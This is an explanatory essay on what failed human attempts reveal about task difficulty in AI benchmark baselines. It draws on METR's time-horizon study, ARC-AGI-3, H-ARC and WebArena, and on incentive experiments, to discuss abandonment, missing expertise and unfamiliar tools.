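# What Human Failures Say About Task Difficulty in AI Benchmarks

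## What does a human attempt at a benchmark task measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers give to AI systems to measure what they can do. A score alone is hard to interpret. If a system solves 60% of the tasks, it helps to know whether a competent professional would solve 95% of them or 10%, and whether the work would take that person a minute or a week. Many benchmark builders therefore have people attempt the tasks too. These attempts form a human baseline, which builders use to compare AI systems with people and to rate how hard each task is.

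A large share of these human attempts can fail. Some fail because the task is hard, but others fail because the person got bored, had never used the software, or lost the work when a server crashed. A benchmark builder who counts every failure as a sign of difficulty will misjudge how hard the tasks are.

### Five attempts at one task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a study from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In one example from the study, the participant (a person who attempts tasks in a baseline, whom METR calls a "baseliner") receives files that show the same data in two formats. The participant has to infer the conversion rules from these files and write a Python script that converts one format into the other. METR rates the task at 56 minutes.

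Suppose five people try the task. The people and their times are invented, but each attempt ends in an ordinary way. A grader, which can be a program or a person, decides whether each submission is correct.

| How the attempt ended | Time on the clock | Pass/fail record | What a reviewer could learn about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50 minutes | Pass | It can be done, and this person needed 50 minutes |
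| Wrong submission: the script misapplies one rule | 40 minutes | Fail | One rule is easy to get wrong, provided that the grader is right |
| Abandonment: the participant stops and moves on to other work | 25 minutes | Fail | Very little, unless someone knows why |
| Time limit: the participant is still working | 8 hours | Fail | This person needs more than 8 hours |
| Technical fault: the machine crashes and the script is lost | 30 minutes | Fail | Next to nothing |

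The crash has no bearing on how hard it is to infer conversion rules from examples. It is a confound, a cause of failure other than the demands the task is meant to test. The abandonment may be one too, or the participant may have looked at the files, correctly judged that the problem was beyond them, and left. Telling these cases apart requires more than the pass/fail record, and a recording of the attempt might be enough. Anyone who sees only the third column will miss these distinctions and conclude that four people in five cannot do the task.

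### Solvability, success rate and task length

Failed attempts cause confusion partly because people want different things from a baseline. One is solvability, meaning whether anyone can complete the task from the instructions and tools provided. A single genuine success shows that the task is solvable, however many other attempts fail. METR applied this standard to its own suites by having people complete every task at least once. Many of the attempts came from in-house staff or followed a different procedure, so METR left them out of its baseline figures. That seems right, because a colleague's success is poor evidence of how long a task would take a stranger, even though it shows that the task is not broken.

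The success rate here is the share of all attempts that succeed, whatever caused the others to fail. In the invented example it is one in five, or 20%. Excluding the crash raises it to 25%, and excluding the abandonment as well raises it to 33%. Which figure to use depends on what is being measured. The 20% is how often an attempt under these exact conditions produces a correct script, crashes included, while the 33% is closer to how often a person who keeps trying on a working machine produces one.

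A task's length is the time it is rated to take a person. METR calculates it from successful attempts only, so the example yields one usable number, 50 minutes. Leaving out the participant who worked for eight hours without finishing biases the result towards short times.

A task can be hard in terms of the chance of success but easy in terms of the time it takes, or the reverse. Guessing a stranger's four-digit code from a vague hint takes a minute and nearly always fails, while copying out a long table by hand takes all day and nearly always succeeds. A builder who asks which task is "harder" has to say which measure they mean.

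### Difficult for whom?

A task's difficulty also varies between groups of people, sometimes by a lot. The difficulty that a baseline can measure is how likely a stated group is to solve the task under stated conditions, and how long they need.

Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few repair jobs in METR's own code. They timed the maintainers, who knew the code, and then gave the same jobs to outside contractors of the kind who had supplied METR's baseline. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one job, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both produced work METR could use without changes. On another, the maintainer finished in 20 minutes with full marks, while the contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the work still needed changes. A pass/fail table would therefore record the same job as a pass for one group and a fail for the other. The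 test covered too few jobs and people to establish the size of the gap, but a factor of five or more is hard to explain by chance alone.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current measurements, METR recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, could finish in 2 hours.

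The stated conditions also include the tools and time allowed. Most programming tasks take longer when AI assistants are forbidden. Many professionals can do the data-conversion task, but most of them would fail it with a 30-minute limit, even if the instructions stayed the same.

### How METR collected its attempts

METR's study will be the running example from here on, because it is large and because Kwa and colleagues describe their failures with some candour. It used three suites of tasks:

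- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people anywhere from a minute to about 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, each meant to fill a working day of eight hours.
- SWAA, which METR wrote for the study, supplied 66 one-step tasks that take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

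METR hired outside professionals for the two longer suites. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked on Vivaria, METR's platform for running AI systems on tasks, so that people and AI systems faced the same environment. METR recorded the participants' screens and audio and reviewed the recordings by hand, mainly to catch cheating. It also paid bonuses for success and for speed, which affected when people gave up. METR's own employees did the one-step tasks on a separate web application with a more accurate timer.

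Each suite's rules determined how an attempt could end. In the multiple-choice part of SWAA, participants could answer only once, so a wrong answer was final. In the fill-in-the-blank part, they could keep trying until they got the answer or chose to skip, so nobody could fail by submitting a wrong answer. On HCAST, participants worked towards a target score. On RE-Bench, METR gave them eight hours and told them to score as high as they could.

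Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded (51%). On SWAA, 236 of 249 succeeded (95%).

Neither percentage measures difficulty. METR began with 71 one-step tasks and discarded those that more than one participant had failed, which left 66. A high success rate on the remaining tasks is partly a result of that filter.

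The 51% comes from 286 successes in 558 attempts, but in their appendix Kwa and colleagues report the same 286 successes from approximately 460 attempts on HCAST alone. If both statements are correct, none of the other hundred or so attempts succeeded. The likely explanation is the way RE-Bench was scored. Its participants had no pass mark to reach, and METR set one afterwards from the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. Their attempts ended in a score, so they may not have been included in the count of successes. Kwa and colleagues do not break down the difference between 460 and 558, so this is an inference.

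Even the HCAST figure of 62% (286 out of 460) may understate how often people succeeded on the relevant tasks. To arrive at the 286, METR removed failed attempts, but also attempts on HCAST tasks that the study did not use and attempts with other problems, such as a participant using forbidden AI tools. If the 460 includes all three kinds, the 174 removed attempts were not all failures.

### From several times to one task length

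When several participants succeed at a task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish the data-conversion task in 28, 56 and 112 minutes, the product is 175,616, and the task length is its cube root, 56 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 65 minutes.

The difference grows when one person is very slow. If the slowest participant takes 448 minutes instead of 112, the ordinary average rises to 177 minutes, more than three times what either of the other two needed. The geometric mean rises to 89, because someone who takes twice the typical time balances someone who takes half. This suits the data, because the participants' times were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the success of AI systems better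 than the ordinary average did.

Whatever the formula, the task lengths rest on little data. Of the 97 HCAST tasks, 76 have a length based on timed human successes. If all 286 successes belong to those tasks, each has fewer than four on average, and Kwa and colleagues describe the times as probably noisy. METR had no successful baseline attempt to use for the other 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths partly from similar tasks and partly from informal trial runs.

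The time recorded for a task also includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, these steps often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. A 10-minute rating might therefore include two and a half to seven and a half minutes that have little to do with the problem itself.

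### How human time enters an AI system's score

METR uses these task lengths to calculate a time horizon for each AI system: the task length at which the system should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The formula is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task, t is the human task length, and h is the system's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 50%, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

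An error in t changes the predicted chance of success, p. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages about 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. If a system has a horizon of 112 minutes and a task is rated at 56 minutes, the task is one halving shorter than the horizon, so p = σ(0.6), or about 65%. If the rating is wrong and the task really takes people 112 minutes, p drops to 50%.

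In practice METR runs the calculation in the other direction. It gives each task to the AI system about eight times, records the successes and failures, and finds the values of h and β that fit them best. The formula depends on h and t only through their ratio, so if every human time in the suite were half of what it should be, the fitted horizon would also be half of what it should be. A system that solved half of the "one-hour" tasks would get a horizon of one hour instead of the correct two.

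The formula adapts one from item response theory, which is used in educational testing to predict whether a person will answer a question correctly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Statisticians estimate that difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so each wrong answer raises the estimate. METR uses log t instead of that estimate. Since t comes only from successful attempts, a human failure does not directly affect it. If fifty people tried the data-conversion task and all failed, its length would still be 56 minutes, based on the same three successful times.

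Human time is still a useful stand-in for difficulty. Averaged over the AI systems in the study, success fell as the logarithm of human time rose, with a correlation of magnitude 0.91. Human time is a much rougher guide for any single task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

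An error in one task's length usually does little harm in a suite of this size. Errors in the same direction across all the long tasks are more serious, because the horizons of the strongest systems depend on those tasks and measured human times are scarcest for them. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and revised the human time estimates for 26 of the existing ones. The new suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them.

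## What does it mean when people give up?

Measured times are scarce for METR's longest tasks partly because so many people fail at them. Kwa and colleagues note that the success rate on the longer tasks is often below 50%. In some of these failures, the person gave up. People give up because a task is too hard for them, but also because they are interrupted, find the work dull or can earn more on another task.

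### How METR's pay encouraged people to stop

METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts alone, so it designed its pay to get as many of them as it could. According to Kwa and colleagues, this gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Other participants gave up for reasons METR could not establish, though Kwa and colleagues suggest interruption and boredom.

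Suppose a participant has spent 25 minutes on the data-conversion task and thinks they have a 50% chance of finishing it in another hour, for a bonus of $100. Staying is worth an average of $50 an hour. Another task on the list offers a 90% chance of earning $60 for half an hour's work, or an average of $108 an hour. The participant should switch, even though they would have solved the first task half the time. If the best alternative were worth only $30 an hour, they should stay. So the decision to quit depends on the other tasks available as well as the task itself.

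A quick guess is harder to spot than an early exit because it is recorded as a wrong submission. Counting only abandoned tasks therefore misses people who gave up by submitting an answer they did not believe.

It is unclear how much this affected METR's data. Kwa and colleagues say that a "substantial fraction" of the human failures had causes that would not apply to AI systems, but they include a lack of expertise among those causes and do not say how many failures each cause accounts for.

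### Early exits in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games called environments. They come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and then complete a series of levels. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports testing 414 candidate environments on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, over 2,893 attempts. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. The foundation asked them to wrap up an environment after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30, and nobody could try the same one twice.

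The $5 was the same for easy and hard environments, so anyone stuck on a hard one could earn more by leaving it. A small group did this throughout, rushing through the environments and often dropping the hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misreading of the incentives, but the group seems to have read them correctly, because with a fixed fee and a flat rate per solution, participants earn the most in 90 minutes by skipping hard environments. Excluding these sessions removes the obvious cases, but someone who worked properly on seven environments and skipped two hard ones probably stayed in the data with two failures.

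The foundation also reports how long attempts lasted. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones. More than half of the failures ended long before the 20-minute prompt, so the time limit cannot have caused most of them. Participants also could not fail by submitting a wrong answer, because they could restart a level at any time and played until they finished every level or stopped. In most of the short failures, participants probably gave up, although the end of the session must have interrupted some.

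It is tempting to go further and say that people quit too soon, and that many would have succeeded with another two or three minutes. The medians do not show this, for several reasons:

- The two figures come from different mixes of environments. Easy environments supply most of the successes and hard ones most of the failures, so the 8.1 minutes is no guide to how long the people who failed would have needed.
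- A success requires every level, which takes a certain minimum time, whereas a participant can quit at any moment. Failures would tend to be shorter even if everybody stopped at exactly the right point.
- The foundation counted a play as an attempt only if it involved more than 30 actions and lasted under 30 minutes. People who left almost at once are missing, and so are those who struggled until the cutoff.

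The last of these may matter a good deal. Participants averaged about nine environments per session, which would make nearly 4,400 plays for 486 people, but the foundation reports a third fewer attempts. Very short plays and excluded sessions may explain the difference.

Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024) made a fairer comparison, between people facing the same problems, in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*. They gave 300 people 40 minutes to take Raven's Progressive Matrices online, a test in which people complete increasingly hard visual patterns, and timed each answer. People took longer over the hard items, but mainly when they went on to answer correctly. The best-scoring quarter spent about three times as long on the hard items as the worst-scoring quarter. Differences in how people responded to difficulty explained about 42% of the variation in scores.

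Cheyette and Piantadosi take this as a sign that the test partly measures motivation. To check whether a few careless participants explained the result, they kept only the 176 people who had answered the first three items and at least a quarter of the test correctly, and the pattern held. But the time people spend may also depend on their ability. Someone who can see a solution taking shape has more reason to carry on than someone who sees nothing. Cheyette and Piantadosi recorded how long people spent but did not experimentally vary it, so their data fit both explanations.

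### Dropouts in H-ARC

The first ARC benchmark, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on all 800 public puzzles, 400 in a training set and 400 in a harder evaluation set.

The study recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each person received five random puzzles from one of the two sets. They had three attempts at each puzzle, learned after each attempt whether it was right, and had to describe their solution in words. Individual puzzles had no time limit. On average, ten to twelve people completed each puzzle.

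| | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 783 | 946 |
| Participants who left before finishing | 90 (11%) | 242 (26%) |
| Share of puzzle results missing | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Average success rate | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Success rate if all missing results were failures | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| Success rate if all missing results were successes | 77.2% | 68.9% |

For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution. Persistence helped a lot. On the evaluation set, people were right 47.8% of the time on the first submission, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three.

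Most of the people who left gave no particular reason. LeGris and colleagues suggest they might have left because the puzzles were too hard, something went wrong technically, the experiment was uninteresting, the instructions were unclear, or time ran out. Only the first of these reasons is clearly about the puzzles.

LeGris and colleagues could not tell which reason applied to whom, so they calculated how much the dropouts could have changed the result. For each person who had completed fewer than five puzzles, they added randomly drawn puzzles to reach five and marked the added ones as failures. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results to get the pessimistic estimate. For the optimistic estimate, they used the same procedure but marked the added puzzles as successes.

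A rough calculation gives nearly the same range for the evaluation set. If 13.3% of the results are missing and all of them are failures, the success rate falls to 64.2% × 0.867, or about 56%. If all of them are successes, the rate is 13.3 points higher than that, or about 69%. The range for the training set is narrower than its missing data would suggest, probably because the first 241 participants had ten puzzles each and the procedure filled in results only up to five.

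LeGris and colleagues consider both estimates somewhat unrealistic. Someone who left because of a technical problem would probably have solved some of the remaining puzzles, but nobody has reason to think that the dropouts would have solved them all. The estimates still work well as limits on the effect of dropping out, and they show that dropping out cannot explain why people failed on about a third of the evaluation puzzles.

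Dropout figures do not cover people who stayed but stopped trying. A participant who was tired of a puzzle could get to the next one by using up three submissions, and some seem to have done this. Among the first 340 people, about 8% of wrong second and third submissions repeated the same person's earlier wrong answer to that puzzle. LeGris and colleagues then blocked repeats. On the evaluation set, 5.4% of wrong submissions were unchanged copies of the input grid, which participants could make with a button. Some of these will be honest mistakes, but others look like people clicking through to the next puzzle.

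The pay gave people little reason to keep trying. Everyone received $10, plus $1 if they had solved and adequately described a puzzle chosen at random from their five. Solving one more puzzle was therefore worth about 20 cents on average, for roughly six minutes' work. Better-motivated people could score higher than 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues similarly note that the averages describe online workers paid at this rate, and that a different rate might have produced different averages.

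### What happens when people are paid to try harder

To find out how many failures come from lack of effort, a researcher has to change the effort and keep the test the same. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) did this with 447 high-school students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai. All of them took a 25-minute test of 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds. The result had no consequences for the students. Immediately before the test, half of the American students got $25 in one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Students in Shanghai had an equivalent offer in local currency. The money was a surprise, so it could not make students study more beforehand, and any gain had to come from effort during the test.

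The American students with the envelope got between 1.36 and 1.59 more questions right, or about six percentage points. In Shanghai the gain was about a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from chance. The published version, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), adds a fourth Shanghai school and reaches the same conclusion.

American students who weren't paid left more and more questions blank as the test went on. Those who were paid answered about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half. The share of answered questions that they got right also rose, by about 4 points, so they were not just guessing. This means the unpaid students left some questions blank because they had stopped trying, not because they couldn't answer them.

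Students whose predicted scores were far below the American average also answered more questions when they had money at stake, but their scores hardly changed. Gneezy and colleagues think these students may not have understood the material. More effort turns a failure into a success only if the person can do the task.

Other research supports this, though the size of the effect varies widely. Cheyette and Piantadosi cite a meta-analysis by Duckworth and colleagues, in which paying people for performance raised IQ scores by up to about 15 points. The recent memory study *Reducing cheap talk?* cites Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 experiments on judgement and decision-making. Camerer and Hogarth concluded that pay helps only where it increases effort and effort improves the result, and they found a handful of experiments in which pay made people do worse.

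Gneezy and colleagues, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation all paid people for correct answers. Payment kept Gneezy's students working because they had only one test and no other way to earn the money. It gave METR's contractors and ARC's participants at the San Francisco centre a reason to quit, because they had other tasks to move on to.

### Why quitting still carries some information

Abandoned attempts provide some evidence about difficulty. In the invented example, the decision to leave depended on the chance of success and the time still needed. As a task gets harder, the chance of success falls and the time needed rises, so other things being equal, people should quit hard tasks more often. The participant is also often the best judge of whether they are making progress.

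The H-ARC figures fit this. The dropout rate was 26% on the evaluation set and 11% on the training set, and the average success rate was lower on the evaluation set. The comparison is imperfect because LeGris and colleagues ran the two sets in separate phases. Participants also took about 29 minutes on average for the evaluation puzzles and 23 for the training puzzles, for the same $10, so some may have left because they felt the work took too long for the pay.

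Gneezy and colleagues point out that students who guess quickly on school tests, or report making little effort, may have stopped trying because they could not answer the questions. A benchmark builder who treats every early exit as noise could therefore discard evidence that a task is difficult.

In other settings, people quit before they could have known how hard the task was. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), online workers rated the truthfulness of statements. Of 681 workers, 355 abandoned the job. Over half of those (184) left right after the opening questionnaire, before rating any statements, so they cannot have been reacting to the difficulty of the ratings.

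An abandoned attempt is evidence of difficulty only to the extent that people quit more often when they cannot solve a task than when they can. One experiment in *Conditions under which college students cease learning* found no such difference. Students had a limited time to divide between several learning problems, one of which had no solution. The unsolvable problem was abandoned by 54% of them, and a solvable one by 60%. The most abandoned problem, at 78%, was meant for overlearning, which is practice beyond the point of mastery. Quitting was the most common outcome on every problem only in this timed version of the experiment, so time pressure probably caused much of it.

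When someone gives up on a task, how much we can infer about its difficulty depends on the conditions. A participant who leaves after three hours, despite having nothing else to do and a good bonus on offer for success, probably found the task hard. One who leaves after four minutes, with eight other tasks waiting, may just have thought the next one would be quicker.

### How studies detect and reduce abandonment

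The easiest remedy is to ask people why they are leaving, but they have to be asked at the moment they quit. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, workers could leave an optional comment at the end of the job, and in the vast majority of the comments they said they had enjoyed it. But about half of the workers had already abandoned the job by then. Many people won't answer even a well-timed question, especially online, where they can just close the window.

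Activity logs do not depend on anyone's cooperation. LeGris and colleagues stored every edit that participants made to a grid, almost 345,000 actions on the evaluation set alone, so researchers can see whether someone was still trying out ideas when they left or had hardly begun. The ARC Prize Foundation looked at which level people had reached when they stopped, and watched replays of their play. If most people leave at the same level, they are probably leaving because it is hard or unclear. Exits scattered across all the levels are more likely to come from boredom or interruption. METR's screen and audio recordings could serve the same purpose, though someone would have to review hours of them.

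Shorter sessions can reduce the number of people who leave, so LeGris and colleagues cut their experiment from ten puzzles to five. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares two versions of a job much like the one above. The later version, which had two more questionnaires and one more rating for each statement, had a higher abandonment rate than the earlier one. Of 2,742 workers, 75% abandoned the longer version, nearly all of them after the first statement. A task that takes a professional eight hours cannot be shortened this way without becoming a different task.

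The last thing the builder could change is pay. A bonus that rises with a task's difficulty would remove the reason to skip hard tasks, but a builder who already knew how difficult each task was would have less need of a human baseline. The builder could start with rough estimates and correct the bonuses as results came in. Paying by the hour also removes the reason to switch, but it risks rewarding people who sit in front of a task without working on it. A third option, suggested by the contrast between the schools and the benchmarks, is to keep the bonus for success but give each participant one task at a time and offer no other until the allotted time is over. Participants who were stuck would then waste hours at the builder's expense, which is presumably why METR and the ARC Prize Foundation let people move on.

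## When is a failure due to unfamiliar tools or missing expertise?

A motivated participant can still fail because they don't know something. They may not know the field, as when someone who has never programmed attempts the data-conversion task. They may not know a tool or interface. For example, a good programmer who has never seen Vivaria, METR's platform, may write a correct script and then submit it wrongly. Or they may know the field and the tools but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues call this missing knowledge "context", which is information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. A maintainer who has fixed a program's past bugs, for example, can often guess where the next one is.

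People may be able to learn an interface with half an hour's practice, but learning a field takes years. A benchmark builder whose participants don't know the field therefore has to recruit people who do.

### Missing knowledge in METR's baseline

Some participants in METR's baseline failed because they lacked expertise, and this may be partly due to how METR assigned the tasks. METR tried to match participants with suitable tasks, but the participants' skills varied a lot and the tasks called for many different skills, so some matches were probably poor. If a machine-learning engineer fails a cybersecurity task, the poor match may explain the failure more than the task's difficulty does.

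A reviewer who looks at the failures on a hard task afterwards can blame nearly all of them on a lack of expertise, because the harder a task is, the fewer people have the expertise for it. Benchmark builders can avoid this by deciding who is qualified before the attempts begin, and then counting the failures of everyone who qualified.

Some people have the knowledge but can't recall it immediately. In the 50 recordings that METR staff watched, participants spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another). METR had designed these tasks to need little context. Looking things up usually delays people by minutes without making them fail, but it could cause a failure under a short time limit.

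The effect of context is clearest in the repair jobs on METR's own code. METR has times from both maintainers and outside contractors for four of them:

| Repair job | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an analysis step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1.0 |
| Add reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
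| One half of a two-part request (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1.0 |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

The ratios range from under 6 to over 18, but the extra time varies less, from 64 to 93 minutes. This looks like a roughly fixed amount of time spent learning the code. Four attempts are too few to establish that, especially as the contractor on the reweighting job never reached an acceptable solution.

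SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, provides similar evidence. Its time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave a few of the bugs to contractors who had not. Four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted. If unfamiliar code adds about an hour to every job, a five-minute job takes 13 times as long and a six-hour job only a sixth longer. Lack of context would therefore distort the ratings of short tasks most. It could also cause failures. With a 30-minute limit, all four contractor attempts in the table would have failed, on jobs that took maintainers 20 minutes at most.

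Lack of context can be hard to separate from unfamiliarity with tools or missing expertise. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?". DVC is a tool for managing data and rerunning analyses. Bootstrapping is a standard statistical method for estimating uncertainty, so forgetting it is a gap in field knowledge. The reweighting job involved bootstrapping, and its description was a title and one sentence. Kwa and colleagues attribute the result to context, but only one contractor attempted the job, and that person's weak knowledge of statistics could also explain it.

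### Do builders know why people failed?

Few benchmark builders sort human errors by cause, but *WebArena* (2023) nearly does. It tests whether AI systems can carry out requests on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and GitLab, where programmers manage shared code. Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of the tasks and completed 78%. Based on recordings of the attempts, *WebArena* attributes half of the failures to misreading the request (giving a distance instead of a travel time), leaving out part of the answer, or leaving an action half done. In the other half, what the students did was further from what the request required.

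In *VisualWebArena* (2024), a related benchmark whose tasks involve images, seven college students completed 89% of 230 tasks. Most of their mistakes were also minor, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. On tasks that required an exhaustive search, students often gave up after 5 to 10 minutes because they assumed the task was impossible.

These categories describe what went wrong but not why. A student who fills in half of a product form may be careless, or may never have used shop-management software and not know which fields matter. The mix of failures also depends on who participates. *WebArena* acknowledges that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a shared project), whereas most computer science students do. Participants drawn from the general public would probably have failed more often because they lacked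 knowledge.

When a benchmark doesn't report why people failed, readers can draw conclusions that the numbers don't support. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the 78% human success rate as evidence that many *WebArena* tasks "cannot be performed". But the published percentages correspond exactly to 133 successes in 170 attempts, so each task seems to have had one attempt by one student. Another student might have succeeded where the first one failed. *WebChoreArena* (2025) did find errors in some of the tasks, but it found them by checking the tasks themselves.

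### Supplying the missing knowledge

A better way to test whether missing knowledge causes failures is to supply it and see what changes. *VideoWebArena* (Jang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with 74 tasks from *WebArena* and *VisualWebArena*. Two people attempted each task, one with a short video tutorial and one without.

| | Without tutorial | With tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Success on *WebArena* tasks | 82.6% | 93.1% |
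| Average number of steps | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Success on *VisualWebArena* tasks | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| Average number of steps | 12.4 | 8.2 |

The failure rate fell by more than half on both sets of tasks, but the numbers are small. The *VisualWebArena* percentages are consistent with 32 and 39 successes out of 44, a difference of seven tasks. The participants were three of the study's authors, who knew these websites better than most people do, so people less familiar with the sites might have gained more.

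A bigger problem is that the videos taught specific procedures rather than giving a general introduction to the website. One shows how to buy the cheapest item, and a matching task is to buy the cheapest red blanket. Anyone who has watched the video no longer has to work out the procedure. Some of the improvement therefore came from making the task itself easier, and the study can't separate this from the benefit of knowing the website.

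Practice can also distort a comparison between people and AI systems. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case involving nested grammar. In a sentence like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", which comes much earlier. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled the hardest of these sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Lampinen (2023) gave the models a few examples in the prompt to match this preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

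Unfamiliar test formats may not affect everyone equally. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If people respond similarly, an awkward interface will lower the weakest participants' scores the most and exaggerate the differences between people.

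### When is unfamiliarity part of the difficulty?

Human failures caused by a lack of expertise are still related to a task's difficulty, even if that lack would not hold back an AI system. A task that requires rare knowledge is hard for most people, and a benchmark builder may have included it for that reason.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a useful test for separating the two. They consider the demands that a test adds to the ability it is supposed to measure. Such a demand matters if it lowers performance, and it is incidental if it is conceptually independent of that ability. For human baselines, this suggests a rule in three steps:

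1. Before looking at the results, write down which ability the task tests and which group of people the rating describes.
2. Imagine giving the participant the missing knowledge. If they would still have to show the ability, the knowledge is incidental and its absence is a confound. If the knowledge does most of the work for them, its absence is part of the difficulty.
3. Where possible, give the knowledge to some participants and check that more of them succeed.

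One *WebArena* request reads "Checkout merge requests assigned to me". To succeed, the participant must reach the GitLab page that lists them. Suppose a participant fails because they have never heard of a merge request. If the task tests only whether people can find their way around a website, their unfamiliarity with the term is a confound, because a one-line definition would remove it and they would still have to find the page. But *WebArena* was not designed around tasks that an average user could do without domain knowledge. By that standard, the failure shows that the task is hard for the general public, which is not the group *WebArena* tested.

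A second participant knows what a merge request is but can't find the right menu. Finding it is almost the whole task, so their unfamiliarity with GitLab is part of the difficulty, whether the task tests navigation alone or navigation plus domain knowledge. But the programmer's trouble working out how to submit a finished script on Vivaria isn't part of the task's difficulty, because submitting has nothing to do with converting data.

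Many other cases can be settled by looking at the reference group, the people whom the rating describes. METR's task lengths describe how long tasks take someone who knows the field but not the project. METR therefore has good reason to exclude failures by people who lack the field knowledge, provided that it can identify them without using their results. Everyone in the reference group is new to the project, so the extra time and failures this causes belong in the rating.

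This reference group also suited the AI systems that METR tried on its repair jobs. They knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code, and they succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. The AI systems failed in all of about 30 runs at writing comments in ten files, a job the maintainers finished in under five minutes. Those failures would be baffling if the job were rated at five minutes, but they are unsurprising given that it took the contractor 93. Newer systems may cope better with unfamiliar code than these did in 2024, but unfamiliarity still causes some AI failures. In *LiveAgentBench* (2026), one AI agent reached an unfamiliar website but couldn't find the entry for the data it needed.

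METR's contractors had less context than ordinary employees, which made tasks take longer. But Kwa and colleagues think the contractors were also probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the task lengths. There is no particular reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### The cost of practice and screening

When unfamiliar tools confound the results, the easiest remedy is to let people practice on something that doesn't give away the tasks. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested 95 people on 40 puzzles from the first ARC benchmark. Participants first had to solve a very simple puzzle with the on-screen editor and answer three questions about the procedure, such as how many attempts they would get. On average, they solved 84% of the puzzles. H-ARC also began with a tutorial and a quiz. This kind of preparation teaches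 people to use the editor but reveals little about the rules behind the other puzzles.

Complicated software needs more preparation. *WorkArena++* (2024) tests AI systems on office work in software from the company ServiceNow. Its 15 human volunteers watched a 15-minute talk and explored the software for another 15 minutes before attempting up to seven tasks each. Some volunteers were from ServiceNow's own research team and others were students, and half an hour is unlikely to have made them equally familiar with the software. Because of the preparation, the baseline measures how people perform with a little training, not how first-time users perform.

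In *WebDS* (2025), a benchmark of data analysis on the web, all the participants learned the interface and did one warm-up task, then succeeded 90% of the time. Because there was no group that skipped the warm-up, we can't tell how much it contributed to their success rate.

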